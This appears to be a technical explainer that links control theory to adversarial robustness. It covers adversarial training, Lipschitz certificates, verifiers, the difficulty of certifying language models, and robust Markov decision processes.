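The proportional model averages out random noise, so it is three times as accurate without an attack but nine times as fragile under one. The penalty favors the model that uses only the strong input. In this example, robustness reduces accuracy because the weak inputs carry useful information that an attacker can erase.

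### Gradient descent as an H-infinity method

Ordinary training also solves a worst-case problem, though a different one. *Stochastic gradient descent* updates the weights after each example, or after a small batch, instead of after a pass through all the data. Suppose the labels follow y_i = x_i·w + v_i, where w stands for the unknown true weights and v_i is noise of any kind. For a squared loss and step size η, the update is

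w_i = w_{i−1} + η(y_i − x_i·w_{i−1})x_i.

Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, start from an exact balance that holds at every step:

‖w − w_{i−1}‖² + ηv_i² = ‖w − w_i‖² + η(1 − η‖x_i‖²)e_i² + ηp_i².

Here e_i is the gap between the label and the prediction, and p_i is the error in predicting the noise-free label. The left side contains the weight error before the step and the new noise, and the right side contains the weight error after the step and the prediction errors.

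If η is at most 1/‖x_i‖² for every example, the term with e_i is never negative. Dropping it and adding up all the steps shows that the final weight error and the prediction errors together have no more energy than the initial weight error and the noise. The gain from disturbances to errors is therefore at most 1.

No algorithm can guarantee a gain below 1. Suppose every label equals the prediction of the initial weights w₀. The true weights could be w₀ + d or w₀ − d, with noise that exactly cancels the difference. An algorithm receives the same data in both cases, and in at least one of them its errors have at least as much energy as the disturbances. So the min-max value is 1, and stochastic gradient descent achieves it. Babak Hassibi, Ali Sayed and Thomas Kailath proved a version of this result in the 1990s, using H-infinity theory. Azizan and Hassibi extended it to nonlinear models and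 other losses, with different measures of error.

There is also a probabilistic version, which *A Stochastic Interpretation of Stochastic Mirror Descent* (Azizan and Hassibi, 2019) reviews and generalizes. If the true weights and the noise are Gaussian, the algorithm minimizes the expected exponential of half the summed squared prediction errors. Because of the exponential, rare large errors dominate this expectation.

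None of this protects a model from adversarial inputs, because the disturbances in the theorem are label noise and ignorance of the true weights, and the theorem takes the inputs x_i as given. In the example with one strong and 999 weak inputs, stochastic gradient descent that starts from zero weights and uses the largest step size the theorem permits reaches the proportional weights in a single step. It has the best possible worst-case gain against label noise, but the model it produces loses 92% of its output to an attacker.

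### Adversarial training step by step

To protect a model against altered inputs, developers put the attacker into the training objective:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, L is the loss, and S is the uncertainty set. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, let S contain every change of at most 8/255 per colour value, about 3% of the full range. Their training repeats the following steps:

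1. Start from a small random change to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image.

Their loss also includes a term for the unaltered image, to balance ordinary accuracy against robustness. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation with the ten-step search.

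Step 5 would lower the worst-case loss if the search found the true maximum, but in a deep network the search can stop at a lower peak. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, just as a search for a destabilizing error gives only a lower bound on μ. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change in the set causes an error.

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a search that needed less computation in 2014. Their *fast gradient sign method* takes one step of full size, δ = ε · sign(gradient), which is the exact worst case for a linear model. It raised the error of a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After adversarial training, a larger version of the network misclassified 17.9%, though it still made its remaining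 mistakes with high confidence. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped and left the error at 86% to 90%, as the linear example would suggest. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits, but this benefit has mostly not carried over to harder images.

These early results don't show how well the trained network would have withstood a longer search. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, is also disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks built from linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version usually lay on different pieces, and a path in the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near each image. But counting the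 pieces doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them, so the linear argument may still be a useful approximation.

### Layers as time steps

*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) frames training against an attacker as a control problem in which each layer of the network is a time step. The state x_t is the output of layer t, the layer's parameters θ_t are the control inputs, and x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, θ_t) is the plant. The attacker disturbs the initial state, which is the network's input, and training chooses parameters that keep the final loss low under the worst disturbance. Seidman and colleagues describe this as a special case of H-infinity control. Unlike the feedback controllers in earlier sections, the parameters are fixed in advance and cannot respond to a particular disturbed input.

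In optimal control, the *costate* is the rate at which the final value of the objective changes with the state at each moment. Engineers compute it backward from the end. In a network, the same calculation is *backpropagation*, the standard way of computing gradients layer by layer. Because the attacker's change enters only at the first layer, Zhang and colleagues were able to reduce the computation in 2019. Their algorithm computes the costate with one full backward pass, holds it fixed, and takes several attack steps that need only the first layer's gradient.

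Seidman and colleagues proved that with m full passes and n cheap steps after each, training reduces the gradient of the worst-case loss to a level that depends on

A(1 − μ/L)^(mn+1) + B(n − 1)²,

where A and B are constants, μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its peak, and L limits how fast its gradient can change. More cheap steps bring the attack closer to the peak, which shrinks the term with A. They also make the fixed costate more outdated, which enlarges the term with B. Beyond some point, extra attack steps make training worse, and experiments on a classification problem supported this. But the proof assumes a loss that curves toward a single peak within the attacker's limits, and it excludes networks with the common ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. It explains how to tune the algorithm better than it guarantees the result.

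### Worst-case distributions

*Distributionally robust optimization* replaces the set of changes to one input with a set of probability distributions. The designer minimizes the average loss under the worst distribution in the set. The Wasserstein distance is a common measure of how much two distributions differ. In its simplest form, it is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

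As Seidman and colleagues note, moving every training example by at most ε moves the whole distribution by at most ε. The distributional attacker can therefore do everything the norm-ball attacker can, and more. With 100 examples and a limit of 0.01, the distributional attacker can move every example by 0.01 or a single example by 1. The result on support vector machines used the same shared budget, and the worst case there reduced to a penalty on the weights.

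No such formula is available for deep networks. Seidman and colleagues justify their single-peak assumption with Sinha and colleagues' 2018 distributional formulation, which penalizes the attacker for distance from the original data. In a smooth network, a large enough penalty makes the search for the worst input easy because it outweighs the bumps in the loss. However, a large penalty also keeps the attacker close to the original data, so the easy search covers only small shifts.

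A designer can also relax the worst-case criterion. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a method for data from several environments that minimizes a quantile of the loss across environments instead of the maximum. At the 90% quantile, a model may do badly in one environment out of ten. The quantile doesn't show which one, and that could matter a great deal.

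### Perturbing activations and weights

The inner search is harder for language models because words are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts. The numbers inside the network, called *activations*, vary continuously, so *latent adversarial training* searches for the worst change to the activations at some layer and trains the later layers to give a good output anyway. This can prepare a model for failures that no tester has found a prompt for. But some changes to the activations may not correspond to any possible text, and training against those is conservative in the control engineer's sense.

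*Weight-space adversarial training* applies the worst change to the parameters themselves:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over small ν of L(f_{θ+ν}(x), y) ].

Developers might want this if they release a model that other people will train further. The problem resembles that of fragile controllers, where the unmodelled error is in the controller's own coefficients.

Both methods need a sensible definition of a "small" change, which is harder to give for activations and weights than for pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered this problem in 2014 when they perturbed hidden layers. If the activations had no upper limit, training made them very large, so that a change of fixed size no longer mattered. Goodfellow's group concluded that perturbing the input usually worked better in such networks. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that perturbing the hidden layers worked best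 in a network with bounded activations.

Weights have the same problem. A network that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again computes the same function as one that multiplies by 10 and then by 0.1. If an attacker adds 0.1 to every weight, the output rises by 21% in the first network and by 102% in the second. Limiting the change relative to the size of each layer's weights avoids this. Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure of controller fragility had a similar flaw.

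### Robust accuracy on standard benchmarks

Researchers have measured progress mostly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy against attacks that change pixel values by up to 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in 2024 by training on 500 million images, most of them computer-generated.

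*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 75.3% of attacked images and 93.6% of unaltered ones, while the best ordinary model correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so the record had not changed for some time.

| Images and limit on the change | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy, attacked | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
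|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, and covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a match. The figures for the ordinary models come from published results with different training recipes and data, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

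The robust figures are upper bounds, because a better search could find more errors. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that researchers often measure robustness badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes their advice, which includes adapting tests to the defence, using several kinds of attack, and checking that each search has converged. RobustBench follows part of this advice by using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that does not adapt to each defence.

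Defences have generally done poorly against skilled testers who tailored their attacks to them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, divided defences into those that researchers had broken and those that nobody had yet seriously tried to break. Adversarial training has done better than most, because it gives partial protection even under strong tests.

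### Whether scale brings robustness

The FAR.AI essay disputes the common hope that systems will become robust on their own as they become more capable. One of its reasons is that researchers had trained an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program.

Adversarially trained image models improve slowly with scale. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted a formula to the results. From it, they estimated that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. That estimate could be far off, because their best model used only a little over 10²¹ operations, several hundred million times fewer. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with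 unlimited computation. Better methods also helped. Guided by the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about one percentage point with a model less than a third as large and the same amount of training computation.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report more favorable results for 36 image models, most without adversarial training. They measured how often a model misclassified an altered image after classifying the original correctly. This rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these trends partly overlap. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close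 to it. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute its robustness to its carefully selected training images. However, their tests applied masks, style changes and other distortions without searching for the worst one for each model, so the results are better evidence about unusual inputs than about the worst case.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to benefit from adversarial training. In one experiment with Pythia models classifying spam, the attacker gained at every model size when both attacker and defender doubled their computation. The trend across sizes suggested that the defender might gain the advantage at larger sizes, but this extrapolates from models that are small by current standards.

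The evidence suggests that scale makes adversarial training more effective and makes ordinary models less sensitive to common distortions, but no measurement here shows that scale alone produces worst-case robustness.

### The choice of uncertainty set

All the benchmark figures depend on the size of the norm ball. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 47% for changes of up to 8/255, 33% for 12/255 and 22% for 16/255. For 32/255 it was 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

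A control engineer can often justify an uncertainty set from the hardware, for example by measuring how much an actuator's strength varies. The limit of 8/255 is instead a convention. It is meant to capture changes that people would not notice or that would not change what they see in the image, but it does this imperfectly.

Some changes inside the ball alter what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model. They judged 727 invalid because the original object had become unrecognizable or the image now clearly showed something else. If people labeled all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would be about 90%, close to the limit that the scaling formula predicted.

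The agreement is striking, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only three raters, all from the research team. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The model still fails on about one valid image in five, so a flawed uncertainty set explains only part of its errors.

The scoring rule contributes to the problem. Benchmarks compare the model's answer with the label of the original image, so if an attack has turned a horse into something that looks like a dog, a model that answers "dog" counts as wrong. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls perturbations that change the true class *relevant* and those that don't *irrelevant*. Scoring against the true class of the altered image would be fairer, but Liu points out that researchers usually don't know that class.

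The ball also leaves out many changes that people handle easily, such as rotations, shadows and stickers. Zimmerli and colleagues laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs. Six people still recognized more than 93% of the images at every strength tested, while most of the five models did much worse. Training a network on such patterns protected it against new shapes but not against new colours. Widening the set also has a drawback. The FAR.AI essay cites work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that protection against one type of perturbation can reduce protection against another.

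Robey's thesis explores two alternatives. The first trains a model to withstand most perturbations in the set instead of all of them, as a compromise between average and worst-case performance. The second learns a model of natural variation from data, such as how lighting or weather changes a photograph, and trains the classifier against the variations this model can produce. This brings the uncertainty set closer to the conditions the classifier will meet, but the learned model is another nominal model, and the training does not cover its errors.

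## Proving that a network's output cannot change too much

A better attack could still defeat an adversarially trained model, and only a certificate can rule this out for a stated set of input changes. Many certificates start from the model's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Control engineers would call this number the model's gain.

### Margins and certified radii

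A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest. The *margin* m is the gap between the two highest scores. If the Lipschitz constant is at most L, no change to the input with a Euclidean length below

r = m / (√2 · L)

can alter the choice. The shortest way to close the gap is to lower the top score by m/2 and raise the runner-up by m/2, which moves the list of scores by m/√2. An input change shorter than r cannot move the scores that far, so r is a *certified radius*. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for other norms.

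If the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the certified radius is 0.99 when the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and 0.0099 when L is 100. A large margin alone therefore doesn't show that a prediction is robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

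The certificate proves that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

### Why multiplying layer norms gives a loose bound

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of that matrix. The ReLU function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper bound for the whole network, but the bound is usually very loose.

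For example, the network relu(x) + relu(−x) computes |x|, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Its first matrix turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x. Its second matrix adds the two numbers, which magnifies a change by √2 if both numbers rise equally. The product of the two matrices' norms is therefore 2. But the two ReLU outputs never rise together, because one of them is always zero, so the second matrix never receives the change it magnifies most. A chain of ten copies of this network still computes |x|, but the product of the norms is 1,024.

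Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, so no known method is fast on every large network. Researchers instead look for a bound that is tighter than the product and still computable.

### From the Lur'e problem to LipSDP

In the 1940s the Soviet engineer Anatoly Lur'e studied feedback loops that are linear except for one component, such as an actuator whose force is not proportional to the command. He assumed only that the component's graph lies between two straight lines through the origin. The Lur'e problem is to prove that the loop is stable for every such graph. If the lines have slopes 0 and 1, the component's input v and output w always satisfy

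w · (v − w) ≥ 0.

This inequality is a *quadratic constraint*. An engineer can try to prove stability using an exact model of the linear part of the loop and only this inequality for the other component.

Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer turned this approach into a general method in *System analysis via integral quadratic constraints* (1997). Their inequalities need to hold only in total over time instead of at every moment, so they can also describe delays and uncertain parameters. The small gain theorem uses one of the simplest of these inequalities, that a component's output has no more energy than its input. Engineers can combine many such constraints and have a computer search for a proof by *semidefinite programming*, a form of convex optimization in which a matrix must have no positive eigenvalues.

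Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks under the name LipSDP. They compared the network's response to two inputs. Between any two points, the slope of the ReLU function lies between 0 and 1, so the change Δv in its input and the change Δw in its output satisfy Δw · (Δv − Δw) ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₀ and W₁, LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which the matrix

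M = [[−L²·I, W₀ᵀT], [TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T]]

has no positive eigenvalue. In the basic version, T is a diagonal matrix with one non-negative number, called a multiplier, for each neuron. The multipliers set how heavily the proof uses each neuron's constraint.

For the |x| network, set every multiplier to 1 and L to 1. Then

M = [[−1, 1, −1], [1, −1, 1], [−1, 1, −1]],

which is minus the outer product of the vector (1, −1, 1) with itself. Its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0, so LipSDP certifies a constant of 1, the exact value. Written out, the matrix is a short proof. Let Δx be the change in the input, Δa and Δb the changes in the two ReLU outputs, and Δy = Δa + Δb the change in the result. Then

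Δx² − Δy² = (Δx − Δa + Δb)² + 2Δa(Δx − Δa) + 2Δb(−Δx − Δb).

The first term on the right is a square and the other two are the neurons' constraints, so none of them can be negative. The output therefore never changes by more than the input does.

LipSDP isn't always exact. The network relu(x) − relu(x) is always zero, but LipSDP gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1 because its constraints don't encode that both neurons receive the same input. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a more accurate version with extra constraints that link pairs of neurons, but the lemma behind these constraints is false for ReLU. For example, relu(x) − relu(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x does, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1, yet the linked version can return an upper bound arbitrarily close to zero. The versions with diagonal multipliers remain valid.

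Fazlyab and colleagues found that the version with one multiplier per neuron gave tighter bounds than two rival methods on networks with five hidden layers that classified handwritten digits. But its running time rose from 5 seconds for 500 neurons in one layer to 12 minutes for 3,000. They handled a network of 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the bounds for the pieces, which makes the overall bound somewhat looser. Xue and colleagues sped up the calculation without losing accuracy by splitting the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones.

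### Proving how fast an optimization algorithm converges

Gradient descent is also a feedback loop. The linear part stores the algorithm's current position, and the hard part to analyse is the gradient. Laurent Lessard, Benjamin Recht and Andrew Packard used this view in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2016). The syllabus *Feedback, Learning, and Adaptation* assigns their paper and Megretski and Rantzer's for the same lecture.

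Suppose the curvature of the function always lies between a and b, with a above zero. Let e be the vector from the minimum to the current position, and g the gradient there. They satisfy

(g − a·e) · (b·e − g) ≥ 0,

which has the same form as the ReLU constraint. From this inequality it follows that gradient descent with a step size of 2/(a + b) multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (b − a)/(b + a) at every step. For a = 1 and b = 10, that is 0.82.

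This rate was already known, but the method also covers algorithms with momentum, which repeat part of the previous step. For these, one can search for a proof of a given rate by solving a small semidefinite program. Lessard, Recht and Packard also found a function on which the heavy-ball method, a well-known momentum method, can fail with the standard settings that make it fast on quadratic functions. For curvatures between 1 and 25, these settings make each new step minus one ninth of the gradient plus four ninths of the previous step. Their function has gradient 25x below x = 1, x + 24 between 1 and 2, and 25x − 24 above 2, so its minimum is at 0. From some starting points, the heavy-ball method ends up cycling among 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12 forever.

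The losses of deep networks can curve downward as well as upward, so these guarantees do not carry over to training them.

### Layers that satisfy the bound by construction

A developer can also build a network whose constant is known in advance, for example by keeping the norm of every weight matrix at or below 1, so that the product is also at most 1. But this rules out useful functions. Meeting this limit in the |x| network requires dividing each of its two matrices by √2, so the network computes |x|/2 instead.

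Quadratic constraints lead to less restrictive designs. Alexandre Araujo and colleagues introduced one in 2023, the SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL:

y = x − 2W·D⁻¹·relu(Wᵀx + b).

Developers can choose W and b freely. In the simplest version, D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of the absolute values in WᵀW. This makes D large enough that the squared length of the output change is at most

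|Δx|² − 4 · (a weighted sum of the ReLU constraints).

The weights are positive and the constraints are never negative, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any W. For a single input x, with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|.

Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester published another design in the same year, the sandwich layer. Leaving out an extra scaling of the neurons, it is

y = √2·Aᵀ·relu(√2·Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

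A formula called the Cayley transform produces suitable matrices A and B from unrestricted parameters, so ordinary training works without a semidefinite program. The |x| network is a sandwich layer with A = (1, 1)/√2 and B = (1, −1)/√2. Bin Hu, a co-author of the SLL paper, made the connection to control explicit in a talk abstract, *Bridging Control Theory and Robust Deep Learning*. The abstract describes earlier techniques as developed case by case and proposes a unified framework based on semidefinite conditions.

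A constant of 1 is of little use if the margins are tiny, so developers also train these networks to reach a target margin. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) did this with networks of up to 2 billion parameters. The networks' weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector, and the training algorithm keeps them orthogonal throughout. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the networks shift some of their values sideways, up or down, which also preserves length.

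On CIFAR-10, their best model classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.14, and 55.8% for lengths up to 0.42. The leaderboard models that Bunzel analysed averaged 76.4% accuracy under attack at a length of 0.5. The gap may come partly from loose proofs and partly from attacks that nobody has found. The certified changes are also very small. A length of 0.14, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, changes each value by about 0.65/255, while the usual benchmark for adversarial training allows 8/255.

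The choice of layer seems to matter less than the amount of data. Hu and colleagues compared networks built from seven earlier types of layer, including SLL, and trained with extra computer-generated images. The networks' certified accuracies at 0.14 were all between 76.4% and 78.3%. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some designs use their parameters better than others. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 24.7%, and an SLL network with 1.1 billion reached 23.2%.

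### Randomized smoothing and branch-and-bound verifiers

*Randomized smoothing* needs no special layers. The tester adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of an input, runs an existing classifier on all of them, and takes the most common answer. If the top class would win a share p_A of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

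where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.64, and 99% and 1% give 1.16. This is a Lipschitz certificate too, because averaging over the noise limits how fast Ψ⁻¹(p_A) can change, however erratic the original classifier is.

The tester has to estimate the shares from a sample, so the certificate can be wrong, usually with a probability of at most 0.1%. Even if the classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same label, the tester can conclude only that the true share is at least 99.93%, which limits the radius to 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit to 1.9. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the classifier, so most studies test at most 1,000 images.

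A *branch-and-bound verifier* checks a trained network around one input. It computes bounds on each neuron's value over the allowed changes to that input. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, it picks a ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU is active and one where it is zero, and tries again on each. For a network that computes |x|, one split is enough because the network is linear on each side of zero. But each additional neuron that could be either active or zero can double the number of cases.

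Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this type, came first. Before the competition, Kaulen ran it on networks he had trained to be easy to certify, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| CIFAR-10 network and limit per colour value | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
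|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Seven wider layers, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Seven layers, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The unresolved images make the comparison between the first two networks uncertain. If all of these images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The verifier ran for the equivalent of more than 16 days on the wider network's unresolved images.

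| | Lipschitz layers | Randomized smoothing | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain | Probabilistic | Certain |
| Cost per image | One run of the network | Thousands of runs or more | Seconds to more than 1,000 seconds |
| Largest network | 2 billion parameters | Any that testers can run often enough | 138 million parameters in the competition's tests |
| Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 55.8% at length 0.42 | | 66.0% at 2/255 per value |
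| Certified accuracy, ImageNet | 41.2% at length 0.14, 22.4% at length 1 | 71% at length 0.5 (in 2022) | |

The CIFAR-10 figures are roughly comparable, because a Euclidean certificate must reach a length of 0.43 to cover every change of 2/255 per value. On CIFAR-10, the slow verifier certified a larger share of images than the Lipschitz network did, and it did so on a much simpler network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, smoothing certified by far the largest share. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified the 71% in 2022 by placing an image denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. Of these methods, only Lipschitz layers give a certificate with almost no extra computation each time the model runs.

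All these proofs depend on the software that computes them. One common algorithm approaches the norm of a matrix from below, so stopping it early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found errors of this kind in the code of a published certifier. They built a model that the code certified as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits, but attacks within the certified radius succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58%. The competition gives a verifier 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes problems whose answers the organizers already know. The verifier vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created with the AI coding tool Claude Code, placed second in 2026.

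### Obstacles to certifying large language models

Large language models often have hundreds of billions of parameters, so even LipNeXt is small by comparison. Its guarantee also reduced its accuracy, and it classified only 57% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Developers cannot add Lipschitz layers to a finished language model, so they would have to train a new one.

Language models also use *attention*, an operation that updates each word's vector with a weighted average over the words in the text. The weights depend on the words, which makes the Lipschitz constant infinite. Suppose three words have the values 0, R and −R, and the weights are proportional to the exponential of the product of two words' values. The first word's average is zero, but a slight change in its value shifts the weights toward one of the other two words. The average then changes (1 + 2R²)/3 times as fast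 as the first word's value. This factor is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

Researchers have designed attention with a finite Lipschitz constant, for example by basing the weights on the distance between words, but the constant grows with the length of the text. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network built on attention, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models. The 2026 competition included two small vision transformers that had been simplified for verification, each with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

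Text adds another difficulty because an attacker changes whole characters or words. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted Lipschitz certificates to text by measuring distance as the number of edits. The competition's text benchmark instead uses a language model to turn each sentence and several paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a small classifier on the smallest box that contains all of these lists. The proof covers many points in the box that match no sentence, and it may miss paraphrases that fall outside the box. It also covers only the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and not the language model.

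Neither approach solves the problem of choosing a distance. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction is a single edit that reverses its meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. A certificate that covers edits to a few words could therefore require a model to ignore a change that matters, yet give no protection against rephrased attacks. Outputs are also hard to compare. A certificate for a classifier guarantees that one label stays the same, but a language model can phrase a safe answer in many ways, and nobody has a formula for the margin between safe and harmful answers.

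## Decisions over time when the model may be wrong

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per input, a robot or an autopilot makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. A worst-case analysis of such a system has to cover future states as well as the current one, because an action that seems harmless now may lead to a state where a model error does great damage.

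### The robust Bellman equation

The standard model of decisions over time is the *Markov decision process*. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next. A *discount factor* β between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value V(s) is the expected total of discounted rewards from state s under the best policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

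V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published a robust version. The designer specifies a set U(s, a) of possible probabilities for each state and action, and an imagined adversary picks the worst member:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ].

A computer can solve either equation by guessing the values, substituting them into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β. If β is 0.9, the largest error falls below 1% of its initial size within 44 passes.

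Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 5, and a risky one gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 under the nominal model. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Action | Expected reward, nominal | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risky | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The nominal choice is the risky action, and the robust choice is the safe one, which gives up 1 on average if the nominal model is right. The robust choice depends on whether the range extends below 0.5, where the two actions break even. With a range of 0.52 to 0.68, the robust choice would also be the risky action. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), applications typically use a set of probabilities within some distance of an estimate from data.

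### Why the uncertainty must factor across states

The robust equation uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This is exact only if the true probabilities can also vary separately, a property called *sa-rectangularity*. Often they can't, because one unknown affects several states.

Suppose the chance of rain, p, is the same on Monday and Tuesday and lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A bet on Monday pays 10 if it rains, and a bet on Tuesday pays 12 if it stays dry. Declining a bet pays 5.

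| Policy | Worst expected total, same p on both days | Worst expected total, p may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Decline both | 10 | 10 |
| Bet on Monday only | 9 | 9 |
| Bet on Tuesday only | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Bet on both | 10.4 | 6.4 |

Each bet partly offsets the other's losses, so taking both has the best worst case. The robust equation doesn't account for this because it lets the adversary set p to 0.4 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday. Its answer is still safe, but conservative.

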